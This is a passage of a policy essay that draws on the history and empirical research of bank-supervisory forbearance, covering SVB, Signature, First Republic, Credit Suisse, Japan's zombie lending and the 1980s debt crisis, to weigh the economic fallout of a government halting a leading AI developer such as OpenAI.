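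Earlier action might not have saved the bank. If officials had lowered the governance rating in November 2021 and then taken seven months to prepare an agreement, SVB would have received the agreement around June 2022. By then interest rates had risen and many of the losses already existed. But SVB would have had about nine months before the run to raise capital and arrange emergency borrowing, and it might have kept its hedges.

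### Signature, First Republic and Credit Suisse

Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days after SVB, when its uninsured depositors ran. The FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* gives an expected loss of about $2.4 billion. Like SVB, Signature was officially well capitalized. Examiners had missed chances to lower its ratings, and some of their work was late, according to Reg Report's *Review of FDIC handling of failed Signature Bank cites missed opportunities* (2023). In a review quoted by bankregblog, the FDIC's chief risk officer conceded that the agency "could have escalated supervisory actions sooner." The missed downgrades look like forbearance where examiners already knew of the faults, but the late examinations do not, because supervisors can't choose to tolerate problems they haven't found.

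First Republic is a weaker case of forbearance because examiners had mostly thought that it was managing its risks well, which is closer to misjudgment than to leniency. The bank made large mortgages to wealthy customers at low fixed rates, and about two-thirds of its deposits were uninsured. Customers began leaving when SVB failed, and $30 billion of deposits from 11 large banks did not stop them. Regulators closed First Republic on May 1, and the FDIC, which must choose the cheapest solution, sold it to JPMorgan Chase. The FDIC expected to lose about $13 billion. In a review that September, it blamed contagion from the other failures but also thought that examiners could have been tougher about interest-rate risk. Its inspector general likewise found missed opportunities to lower the bank's ratings.

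Credit Suisse's supervisor, FINMA, acted often but achieved little. FINMA reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank from 2018 to 2022 and listed 382 points that needed correction, 113 of them high or critical risks. It blamed the bank's managers and asked for stronger powers, including the power to impose fines. A year later, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticized FINMA for a 2017 concession that let the parent bank report more capital than the ordinary rules would have allowed. This was traditional forbearance, much like the accounting relief for S&Ls. FINMA's count of its own interventions is also weak evidence of toughness, because in Martynova and colleagues' model a reluctant supervisor may intervene more often than a firm one.

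### Systemically important after all

On Sunday, March 12, 2023, officials used the systemic risk exception to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature, including those with balances above the insurance limit. They feared that uninsured depositors at other banks would withdraw their money when banks opened on Monday. Many of SVB's customers were also about to miss payroll. Officials did not protect shareholders and some other creditors. The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured deposits cost about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks, mainly large ones.

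The Federal Reserve sorted banks mainly by size. SVB had $212 billion in assets and Signature about half as much, so neither faced the strictest rules. Barr conceded that contagion from SVB had consequences "not contemplated by" that system, as quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

Size was a poor guide to the danger SVB posed because it threatened other banks mainly by resembling them. Its failure alerted depositors that several other banks also combined uninsured deposits with unrecorded losses on long-term assets. The same failure in 2019, when interest rates were low, might have worried hardly anyone outside the technology industry. A list drawn up years in advance cannot easily capture a danger that depends on the condition of other banks at the time. A list of systemically important AI developers could have the same problem if a smaller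 developer's model had a flaw that many others shared.

The use of the exception does not prove that SVB was systemically important. Officials had one weekend to decide and, like those who rescued Continental, would have taken the blame for a wider panic. But their fear of a panic had some basis, because First Republic's depositors were already leaving. SVB ended up with an unfortunate combination of the lighter supervision of a midsize bank and the depositor protection usually associated with a giant one.

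### New limits on examiners

Since 2025, American agencies have responded by telling examiners to focus on serious financial risks. The most important change is a rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC proposed in October 2025 and finalized in August 2026. It is the first regulation to define an "unsafe or unsound practice," according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026). Such a practice can justify an order to stop, a fine or the loss of deposit insurance.

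Courts had often relied on a 1966 definition of unsafe or unsound practices, which covered imprudent practices whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new rule in the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an imprudent practice counts as unsafe or unsound only if it has already harmed the bank, or is likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The agencies proposed a lower standard for findings, which examiners could issue if they could reasonably expect material harm under foreseeable conditions or if the bank had broken a banking law. Examiners could raise other concerns only as suggestions.

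Supporters argued that examiners had overwhelmed banks with demands about paperwork and had made policy in private, one bank at a time. The agencies agreed, and cited the failures of March 2023 as a reason to concentrate on financial risk. Opponents replied that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might neglect controls to improve profits. The agencies answered that opponents had not demonstrated the link and that the agencies' own experience did not support it.

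The rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, but SVB is a useful test of it. In November 2021 the bank was profitable and growing. To call its practices unsafe under the new definition, examiners would have had to show that serious harm was likely, which meant predicting a steep rise in interest rates and a run. The liquidity findings might have met the lower standard. The failed stress tests of 2022 broke a regulation, so they would have qualified. The new standard would probably have removed some of the technology findings, leaving examiners more time for other work. But SVB's examiners already had the important facts and were waiting for more proof, so a rule that demands more proof seems more likely to lengthen such delays than to shorten them.

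The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to send senior officials a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This could help, because examiners now risk blame for staying silent about a doubt. At the same time, Bowman has moved to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30 percent. Democratic senators have also asked about reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. If those reports are true, examiners may still think it safer to wait.

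## Do politics and a weak banking sector cause the delay, and is delay ever right?

Reviews of a single failure, such as Silicon Valley Bank's, can establish that officials waited. They are much weaker evidence of why officials usually wait, or of whether waiting usually costs more than acting. To answer those questions, economists compare many banks. But simply comparing banks that supervisors closed with banks they spared is misleading, because the two groups differ in ways an outsider cannot see.

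Suppose two banks publish identical accounts, and a supervisor closes one and leaves the other open. Political connections could explain the difference, or the examiners may have learned from the banks' loan files that the second bank's borrowers were more likely to repay. If the second bank then recovers, leniency may have saved it, or it may have been the healthier bank all along.

To get around this problem, economists look for something that changes a bank's chance of closure but is unrelated to the bank's own condition. They have tried election dates, the health of other banks, and the schedule that determines which agency examines a bank next.

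### Elections

The dates of regular elections don't depend on the health of banks, so if closures become rarer before elections and more common afterwards, bank health is unlikely to explain the pattern.

In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Brown and Dinç (2005) followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its license before an election than after one. The pattern remained when Brown and Dinç controlled for the state of the economy and the condition of each bank.

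The United States has a similar pattern around elections for governor. State agencies charter many banks and can close them, and in many states the governor appoints the official in charge. Liu and Ngo (2014) used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a bank still open today will fail in the next period. They found that banks were about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election. The drop was twice as large in states where the governor controlled both houses of the legislature, and these states accounted for all of the average effect.

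That last result suggests political influence, since a governor without opponents in the legislature can more easily pressure a state agency. But such a governor can also spend more freely before an election, which would help weak banks and their borrowers. Some banks may therefore have avoided failure because they really were in better shape for a year.

Results from a later study of Russia were less clear. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) used monthly data from 2002 to 2020 and also found fewer failures in the 12 months before presidential elections. If officials feared voters, the drop should have been largest among banks whose closure would have hurt them most politically. It was not, and Fungáčová and colleagues call their evidence mixed. The study covered only four election cycles, so it could easily have missed such a difference.

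Together, the three studies make it likely that elections delay some closures. They do not show how much the delay costs, and keeping a bank open a few extra months may cost little. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) also list reasons for delay besides fear of losing an election, including a shortage of staff and a wish to spread the cost to taxpayers over several years. An official deciding whether to halt an AI model that millions of voters use might also prefer to wait until after an election, but there have been far too few such decisions to test this.

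### Weak banking systems

In *Too Many to Fail*, Brown and Dinç (2011) used the same 21 countries to test Acharya and Yorulmazer's idea that supervisors spare failing banks when many others are in trouble. Their competing-risk hazard model treats each way a bank can end as a separate outcome. They found that governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. The effect was stronger for larger banks.

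Delay could also come from the weak economy that usually accompanies a weak banking system, or from fear of contagion, which officials may have. Brown and Dinç allowed for both, as well as for financial crises and the general reluctance to close very large banks. A weak banking system was still associated with delay, which makes a shortage of healthy buyers a more plausible cause. The result for larger banks also fits this explanation, since usually only a large bank can buy another.

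Still, supervisors who judged each bank against the average, as Kasa and Spiegel recommend, would produce the same pattern. So the study is better evidence that supervisors become more lenient in bad times than of why they do.

Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, used American supervisors' decisions to try to infer why they delay closing banks. If closing a bank today would save the insurer $3 million and the supervisor waits anyway, the supervisor must be acting as if closure had some other cost of at least $3 million. Kang and colleagues estimated these hidden costs across many troubled banks and concluded that supervisors wanted to put off expenses, disliked closing the largest and smallest troubled banks, and responded to political influence.

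The weakness of this method is that if examiners waited because private information gave them good reason to expect a recovery, the model would count the wait as reluctance. The reluctance to close the smallest banks is still interesting, because fear of contagion cannot explain it.

### Examiners who take turns

The best evidence comes from banks that have two supervisors. A healthy state-chartered bank usually has a full examination every 12 or 18 months. A state agency and a federal one (the FDIC or the Federal Reserve) may take turns leading these examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank. Federal examiners were stricter and downgraded banks almost twice as often. Differences between banks could not explain this result, since each bank had both kinds of examiner.

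Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, which counts against one part of Kane's account. Local economic conditions seemed to matter more. Rimmy Tomy, of the University of Chicago, similarly suggests that state examiners may hesitate to give bad ratings because they want to protect local credit and jobs. That motive is closer to concern for the public than to self-interest, but it can still delay a closure.

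Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to study the effects of strict supervision in a crisis. State and federal agencies took turns leading each bank's examinations, so the researchers compared banks by whose turn was next when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Comparing banks that had federal examinations with banks that did not would have been misleading, because federal examiners tend to step in when a bank is in trouble.

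This is a natural experiment because a rule unrelated to the banks' health sorted them into groups, much like a coin toss in a medical trial. The two groups were almost identical at the end of 2007. In both groups, the average supervisory rating was about 1.6 (1 is best and 5 is worst), capital was about 11 percent of assets, and borrowers had stopped paying on about 1.2 percent of loans.

One early examination could affect a bank for years. Examiners were short-staffed during the crisis and gave most of their attention to banks they already considered troubled. A bank that happened to have a strict examination early on was more likely to get a bad rating, which then led to more examinations.

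The table shows the estimated effects among about 3,600 banks. All had less than $10 billion in assets and had been in good condition before the crisis.

| Outcome from 2008 to 2013 | Effect of stricter supervision | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory rating | 0.22 points worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 5.7 percentage points higher | 18% |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
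| Date of closure (failed banks only) | 432 days sooner | 962 days after Lehman failed |
| Insurer's loss (failed banks only) | 9.2% of assets lower | 22% of assets |
| Growth in lending | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

These figures come from the October 2025 version. The abstract of the July 2026 revision of *Supervising Failing Banks* describes effects in the same directions but gives no numbers.

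### What strictness changed

If half the banks had strict supervision, the estimates would imply that about 50 in every 1,000 strictly supervised banks failed, compared with 18 in every 1,000 of the others. The effect of strict supervision on failures was about twice as large among banks in areas where house prices had fallen most. Lenient supervisors evidently left open some banks that strict supervisors would have closed.

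More supervision can produce more failures once loans have gone bad, because strict supervisors close banks that lenient ones would have kept open. Before a crisis, strict supervisors can stop banks from making bad loans. This is consistent with other research that Correia and colleagues cite, which finds that supervision makes banks take fewer risks and fail less often.

Strict examiners did much of this by making banks admit their losses. Banks have much freedom in deciding how much to set aside for loans that may not be repaid, and they often had to correct their published accounts after an examination. Among banks that failed after 2007, capital fell by about 9 percent of assets in the five years before failure, and roughly 4 points of that fall appeared only in corrected accounts. In the revised paper, Correia and colleagues emphasize that supervisors usually decide whether to close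 a bank based on its reported capital, which the supervisors' examinations help determine. An examiner can therefore delay a closure by accepting a bank's optimistic valuation of a loan, without deciding to spare the bank.

The estimates for closure dates and losses are much less certain than those for failures, because only 116 banks in the sample failed. The margin of error runs from about two months to more than two years sooner for the closure date, and from no saving to a saving of about 19 percent of assets for the insurer's loss.

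Even if the loss estimate is right, it does not show that strict supervision saved the insurer money overall. It compares the average loss per failed bank, and strict supervisors closed more banks, probably including healthier ones. Suppose again that half the banks had strict supervision, and that every bank had $100 million in assets. The estimates would then imply that each failure cost the insurer about 20 percent of the bank's assets under strict supervision and 29 percent under lenient supervision. For every 1,000 banks, the insurer would pay about $1 billion for 50 failures under strict supervision and $520 million for 18 failures under lenient supervision.

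That rough calculation stops at the end of 2013, so it favors leniency if some of the spared banks failed later. It also leaves out any harm those banks did to borrowers and competitors while they were open. But it shows why a lower cost per failure does not settle whether the lenient supervisors were wrong, because some of the banks they spared may have recovered.

Correia and colleagues estimate that closing banks sooner accounted for at most about a third of the saving, or 3.2 percent of assets. That equals about 15 percent of the average loss, well below the 37 percent that Cole and White gave as an upper limit for delays of similar length. Strictly supervised banks had also paid out less in dividends, which left more money to absorb losses, and more accurate accounts may have made them easier to sell.

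One disadvantage of closing a bank early in a crisis is that fewer buyers may bid for it. The FDIC's auctions of failed banks attracted a third to half as many bidders in 2009–2011 as in 2012–2014. Supervisors who waited may sometimes have got a better price, as Acharya and Yorulmazer's theory would predict, although a bank's assets could have lost value in the meantime.

### The cost to borrowers

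Strict supervision reduced lending by about 6 percent through 2013. Compared with the other banks, those under stricter supervision also closed about 3 percent more of their branches and employed about 2 percent fewer people. By 2018, the difference in lending had disappeared.

Part of the reduction in lending may have been good for the economy. A weak bank can avoid reporting a loss by lending a struggling borrower money to pay interest on an old loan, a practice called evergreening. If strict examiners stopped this, lending would fall without depriving any healthy business of credit. But lending to businesses fell by about as much as lending on property, even though business loans had defaulted less often. Correia and colleagues therefore think some sound borrowers also lost access to credit.

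Granja and Leuz found that lending increased under stricter supervisors, but mostly at well-capitalized banks. A bank that has just had to report large losses has less capital to support new loans. Strict supervision therefore seems most likely to reduce credit during a crisis, when borrowers have the fewest alternatives.

The main argument for leniency in the study by Correia and colleagues is that temporary forbearance can be the best choice when credit is scarce. They accept this, but say they cannot tell whether American supervisors were too strict or too lenient overall. Tomy notes the same limit of the research, and adds that the amount of credit in an economy can depend on which examiner visits a bank. Whatever the right level of strictness, it is hard to defend a system in which a bank's survival depends partly on which examiner it gets.

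The study also provides little evidence about systemically important banks, because the banks it covered were small and most of the failures came from bad loans rather than the kind of run that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank. Closing one of them would rarely frighten customers of other banks. If leniency was sometimes defensible even for these banks, the case for it could be stronger where contagion is a danger, though the losses from waiting could also be larger.

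### How early could supervisors have acted?

American supervisors usually choose when a bank fails. Of 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 closed on a Friday, which the FDIC prefers because it then has the weekend to prepare for reopening. Before deposit insurance, banks failed about equally often on each working day of the week, because their owners or frightened depositors determined the date. Modern supervisors therefore have some freedom to act earlier, provided they can recognize a failing bank in time.

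Correia and colleagues tested how well supervisory ratings predict bank failure. The table shows how often a prediction would correctly rank a bank that will fail within a certain period as riskier than one that will not. The researchers tested each prediction on years they had not used to develop it. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| When the bank fails | Prediction from supervisory ratings | Prediction from published accounts |
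|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 96% | 94% |
| In two to three years | 76% | 83% |
| In four to five years | 66% | 78% |

Ratings are very accurate a year ahead. Of the banks within a year of failure, 70 percent had the worst rating and only 7 percent had one of the two best. But even an accurate warning produces many false alarms when failures are rare. In a typical group of 10,000 banks, about 29 will fail within a year. The ratings can identify about 22 of these while wrongly flagging just under 1 percent of the rest, which could be nearly 100 banks. A supervisor who closed every flagged bank would close several survivors for each bank that was about to fail, though some of those survivors may have recovered only because the supervisor intervened.

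Tomy is less impressed by the accuracy a year ahead. Examiners may wait to give the worst rating until everyone can see that the bank will fail, perhaps to protect their own reputations. The rating would then predict failure very well without helping anyone prevent it. Simple accounting ratios have also long predicted company bankruptcies a year in advance. The table supports this criticism, since published accounts predict failure almost as well as confidential ratings one year ahead and clearly better further ahead.

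Fast growth in lending was the most useful early sign of bank failure. On its own, it predicted failures four to five years away better than examiners' ratings did. Yet examiners rated fast-growing banks only slightly worse than others. Between 2000 and 2007, while lending grew very quickly, the share of banks with poor ratings stayed unusually low.

Supervisors may have overlooked the risk, as many investors did. Or they may have recognized it but found it too hard to restrain a growing, profitable bank, as earlier supervisors did with Continental Illinois. Only the second would be forbearance, and ratings cannot show which happened. Either way, supervisors were least likely to criticize these banks when there was still time to prevent the bad loans.

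### When waiting worked, and when it did not

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) reviewed research on the causes of bank failures and found that nearly all failing banks had serious underlying weaknesses, whether or not they suffered a run. Strong banks that suffered runs usually survived, for example because other banks helped them or investors supplied new capital. Supervisors often justify a delay by saying that a bank is sound and only needs time for a panic to pass, but this evidence suggests that is seldom true of banks that go on to fail. A weak bank also has to earn or raise enough capital during the delay to cover its losses.

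Large American banks managed this in the 1980s. In August 1982, Mexico announced that it could not keep up the payments on its foreign debt, and many other developing countries soon had the same problem. The largest American banks had lent these countries much more than their own capital. If supervisors had made them record the loans at what a buyer would pay, several of them could have become insolvent at once.

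Supervisors instead let the banks keep most of the loans on their books at close to full value, while the banks and the International Monetary Fund negotiated more time for the debtors. For example, suppose a bank has $100 of assets, including $10 of loans to developing countries, and $5 of capital. If those loans are worth only $4, recording the $6 loss immediately would leave the bank $1 short of what it owes. If it can first keep $1 of profit a year for seven years, its capital reaches $12, and it can then record the loss and still have $6 of capital.

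The actual banks followed a similar course. In 1987 Citicorp set aside $3 billion against its loans to developing countries, and other large banks then did the same. From 1989, under a plan named after Treasury secretary Nicholas Brady, banks exchanged many of the loans for bonds and accepted losses. None of the largest American banks failed because of this debt.

This is probably the best case for forbearance in modern American banking. There were no buyers for so many giant banks, and, as Conover told Congress in 1984, supervisors had no way to liquidate even one and pay only its insured depositors. The banks also had other profitable business, so they could build capital while they waited. The debtors were governments, which can recover and resume payments.

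The policy still did serious harm. Many debtor countries spent much of the decade repaying loans while their economies stagnated, and they might have recovered sooner if the banks had accepted losses earlier. Some large American banks also used the time to make new loans on commercial property, and were weak again by the early 1990s. Forcing the banks to accept their losses in 1982 could have caused a banking collapse, but their survival does not prove that waiting was the best policy for everyone.

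Japan shows what can happen when the borrowers do not recover. After land and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, Japanese banks had large losses and too little capital to admit them. Supervisors let them report many bad loans as good, and the banks kept lending to companies that could not have survived without the loans. Major financial firms began to fail in 1997, and the government did not force a thorough cleanup until the following decade.

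*Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) examines what this did to other companies. It estimates that by the early 2000s, banks were using cheap credit to keep alive about 30 percent of the listed firms in the industries it covers. These firms held on to workers and customers that healthier competitors could have used. In industries with many such firms, healthy companies invested and hired less, and productivity suffered.

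Some industries would have done badly anyway, and a weak industry has more struggling firms. Caballero and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing healthy and unhealthy firms within each industry. Healthy firms lost their usual advantage in industries with many subsidized competitors, which a general slump would not readily explain. Correia and colleagues also cite research from Portugal that found on-site inspections made banks less willing to refinance struggling firms. Supervisors in Japan might therefore have limited the harm even without closing many banks.

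Supervisors in the United States and Japan hoped the banks would recover with time. The largest American banks earned enough to absorb losses on a group of old loans, and most eventually recorded those losses. But weak Japanese banks kept lending to borrowers who were unlikely ever to repay. The S&Ls of the 1980s were more like the Japanese banks, since many grew quickly and took new risks while insolvent.

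A supervisor cannot know how a delay will end, but can check during the delay whether the bank's capital, honestly measured, is growing and whether the bank has stopped making the kind of loans that got it into trouble. If neither is happening after a year, waiting another year is hard to defend. A government that left a dangerous AI model in use would need a similar test, such as whether the developer was reducing the danger.

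## Would halting a leading AI developer spread harm as closing a large bank can?

Supervisors have their best excuse for leniency when closing one bank might bring down others. Depositors at other banks may run, creditors may lose money they had in the closed bank, and hurried sales may push down the price of assets that other banks hold. Borrowers also lose a lender they may not be able to replace quickly. Halting a leading AI developer could cause some of the same harm, but mainly by taking away a service.

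### Why customers can leave without causing a run

In a bank run, each withdrawal leaves less for the depositors who stay. An AI developer's customers have no such reason to hurry, because they still get the same service if others expect a halt and leave early. Customers can also replace the halted model with a rival's. Economists call this substitution, and it is the main reason to expect less contagion from a halt than from a bank closure.

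A halt might still alarm people who use other models. A dangerous flaw in one model could make customers suspect the rest, just as Silicon Valley Bank's failure drew attention to banks with similar weaknesses. But unlike a bank, which can fail because people doubt it, a model cannot become more dangerous that way. If rival models did have the same flaw, the government might need to halt them too.

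Investors behave more like depositors, because they don't want to put money into a company that other investors are about to abandon. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put the company's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or roughly $175 billion a year. OpenAI expected only $30 billion of revenue in 2026, so it needed investors to cover most of the difference. A halt of a few weeks might reduce OpenAI's sales only slightly, but if it scared investors away, the company might be unable to pay its suppliers. However, shareholders can usually only refuse to invest more, not demand their money back, so OpenAI would probably run short over months, whereas the run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days.

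### Suppliers and lenders

OpenAI has promised much of its future spending to a few companies. Sarah Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). Myers West helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

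These figures are mostly promises of future purchases, whereas the seemingly much smaller sums that small banks had in Continental Illinois were money they had already handed over. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose future sales, but it would lose the money it had already spent on a data center only if it could not rent that center to someone else. The more immediate danger is the debt of OpenAI's partners, which, according to Warren, had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for the company.

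Whether a firm's losses spread to others depends on how much it owes. Suppose a halt destroys $15 of assets at a bank and at a technology company, each with $100 of assets. If the bank owes $90, it is $5 short, and its creditors begin to lose money. If the technology company owes $20, it still has $65 of capital. An analysis quoted by Mind Matters makes this point about 2008, when investment banks had assets of 30 to 40 times their capital. Most of the largest technology companies have borrowed little by comparison, and OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt the companies it owes.

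That argument is weaker for the smaller companies that own and rent out data centers. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff writes that they have borrowed billions against their chips, buildings and expected rent. The lenders include banks, insurers, pension funds and private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. Many deals also use separate legal entities whose debts do not appear in the technology companies' accounts, which makes it hard to tell who would bear a loss. In autumn 2026, the European Union's three financial supervisory authorities listed private credit among the main weaknesses of the financial system (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit*, 2026).

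Forced sales could make these losses worse. Suppose a lender lends $70 against chips worth $100. If chip prices fall by 40 percent and the borrower defaults, the lender can recover only $60. If several lenders sold seized chips at once, the price would fall further, and the chips would no longer cover loans that had looked safe. Daleep Singh, an economist and former White House official, described the start of this process in a December 2025 Axios article, *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. He expected an OpenAI failure to reduce demand for chips, and with it the value of the collateral.

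Halting one leading AI developer need not spread harm in this way. Its customers would take their work to rivals, which would need more chips to do it. Leicht notes in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that other companies could reuse most of the data centers and chips now committed to OpenAI, though at lower prices. The ability of rivals to take over the work and equipment therefore protects lenders as well as customers. It would protect neither if the government halted every leading developer at once, because the chips would then have far fewer uses.

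### Share prices and growth

A halt could also hurt people who have never lent to an AI company or used its models. About 60 percent of Americans own shares, and seven large technology companies make up about a third of the stock market's value. Myers West cites an estimate that a collapse in AI shares could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth.

A smaller shock came in November 2026, when a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive wiped $500 billion off the value of AI companies in six days, according to Schiff. Myers West's testimony includes an estimate that a $1 trillion fall in share prices reduces consumer spending by about $35 billion. At that rate, the Nvidia losses would reduce spending by $17.5 billion, less than 0.1 percent of the American economy. A $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $700 billion, more than 2 percent of the economy,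 although a rate estimated from ordinary market movements may not hold in a crash.

Investment is a bigger worry. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, much of it on data centers. Singh's rough guess was that an OpenAI failure might stop as much as half of the AI investment then supporting American growth. A temporary halt with a clear end date should frighten investors less than a failure, but an official could not be sure of this in advance and would be blamed immediately if the stock market fell.

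### When the service stops

Unlike the depositors of a failed bank, customers of a halted AI model would have no replacement arranged for them. The nearest recent precedent is a failure of cloud computing services, which rent computers and software to companies over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a cloud outage in October 2025 disrupted many financial firms at once.

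CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, warns that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) are entering banking, power grids and water systems. The article opposes a bill that would let a federal agency order developers to add a shutdown mechanism to their models, but it gives no figures on how many such systems would stop working in a shutdown. Some companies may not know that they depend on a particular model, because they buy software from a supplier that uses it.

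How quickly a customer could switch probably depends on the task. An office that uses a model to summarize letters could try a rival's model the same day. A bank whose AI agent approves payments would have to test the new model, adjust the software around it and perhaps satisfy its own supervisor. A public agency could return the work to its staff if it still employed them.

Rivals also need enough computing power to take on the halted developer's work. In the invented example below, developer A does 40 percent of all AI work and B and C do 30 percent each. Each can do a fifth more than it does now, and a fifth of each developer's work is essential. Rivals fill their spare capacity with essential work first, but they do not turn away existing customers.

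| Developers halted | Work that must move | Room at rivals | Work left without a model | Essential work left without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| A and B | 70 | 6 | 64 | 8 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Halting A alone is disruptive, but the other developers can take over all of its essential work. Halting both A and B leaves some essential work undone unless C turns away ordinary customers. Rivals could add capacity over time by renting the computers that A no longer needs. If all three are halted, no rival is left to rent those computers, and preparations for switching between developers become useless. A government might have to order such a halt if the same dangerous flaw appeared in every leading model.

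Judging by how they handle secrets, military and intelligence agencies would probably find it hardest to switch. A model that works with classified material must run on isolated computers and pass security checks, so if an agency had approved only one developer's model, a replacement might take months. The government could exempt its own agencies from the halt, but that makes sense only when the danger comes from the model's public users. If the model itself behaves dangerously, a military network may be the worst place to leave it running. Officials may also fear falling behind China, but that would be a strategic loss rather than contagion.

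### Are AI companies too big to fail?

The debate over rescuing AI companies began in earnest on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. When an interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that other companies would go on serving customers if OpenAI failed. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised that "there will be no federal bailout of AI." A few weeks later, as the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* points out, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession."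 The two statements are compatible, but an official who believes the second may find it hard to keep the promise in the first, which is the same time inconsistency that bank supervisors face.

In January 2026, Warren asked Altman what help OpenAI would accept. The company had already urged the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit to AI data centers and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers that supply them. Warren argued that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but not for the whole industry, and that OpenAI would benefit from industry-wide guarantees.

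Myers West went further in June, telling senators that a bailout was arguably already under way, citing evidence that included a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that would power Microsoft's data centers, the use of federal land for other data centers, and government help with exports. These measures favor the industry, but most resemble ordinary subsidies, and a $1 billion loan is tiny beside $700 billion of annual spending. They do not show that the government would save a developer that could not pay its debts.

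Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the response to the 2008 crisis, said of AI companies, "They're not banks. They're not too big to fail" (Harikrishnan, 2025, *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*). Furman expects a collapse to resemble the end of the dot-com boom, which caused only a shallow recession. In 2008, by contrast, banks, insurers and money market funds all held mortgage securities that they had believed to be safe. Furman advises OpenAI part-time, which is a reason for caution, although he advised the government to put no money into the industry.

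The disagreement is largely about debt. When share prices fall, shareholders lose wealth, but they rarely have to sell something else to repay a lender. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, argues that the industry's opaque borrowing could make a collapse more like the 2008 crisis. Borrowing has grown since Furman spoke in December 2025. Large technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and by June 2026 Morgan Stanley expected AI-related debt issued worldwide to exceed $500 billion for the year. Comparing these figures exaggerates the increase, because they cover different groups of borrowers. Even so, the growth in borrowing makes Furman's comparison with the dot-com boom less reassuring than it was.

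By late 2026, opposition to a rescue had become a campaign theme for some Democrats. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urged the party to refuse one, and Schiff promised in November that taxpayers would not pay. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), a critical article in a conservative magazine, reported that President Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. A government that owned shares in a developer would lose money by halting it. Bank supervisors have had a similar conflict of interest when closing a bank would drain their own insurance fund.

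Leicht argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual rescue, because the appearance makes it politically risky to withdraw government support. By extension, the same appearance would make it politically risky to order a halt. An official who sincerely refused to bail out OpenAI could still hesitate to give an order that might set off a crash.

### Which AI suppliers do financial regulators treat as critical?

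EU financial authorities have begun to supervise some technology companies directly because so many banks depend on them. They do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Law | DORA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, with powers added in 2023 |
| Who names the suppliers | The three EU financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
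| Suppliers named by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg |
| OpenAI or Anthropic included | No | No |

The British government named its first four suppliers in July 2026 under section 312L of the act (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). It added five more in November. Wraight (2026) explains in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that regulators oversee only the services the financial system depends on, not the whole company.

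AI developers may be next to come under direct supervision in the EU. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2 said specialist developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but gave no date. One of the criteria is whether banks have suitable alternatives, so regulators will have to judge how easily a bank could switch models.

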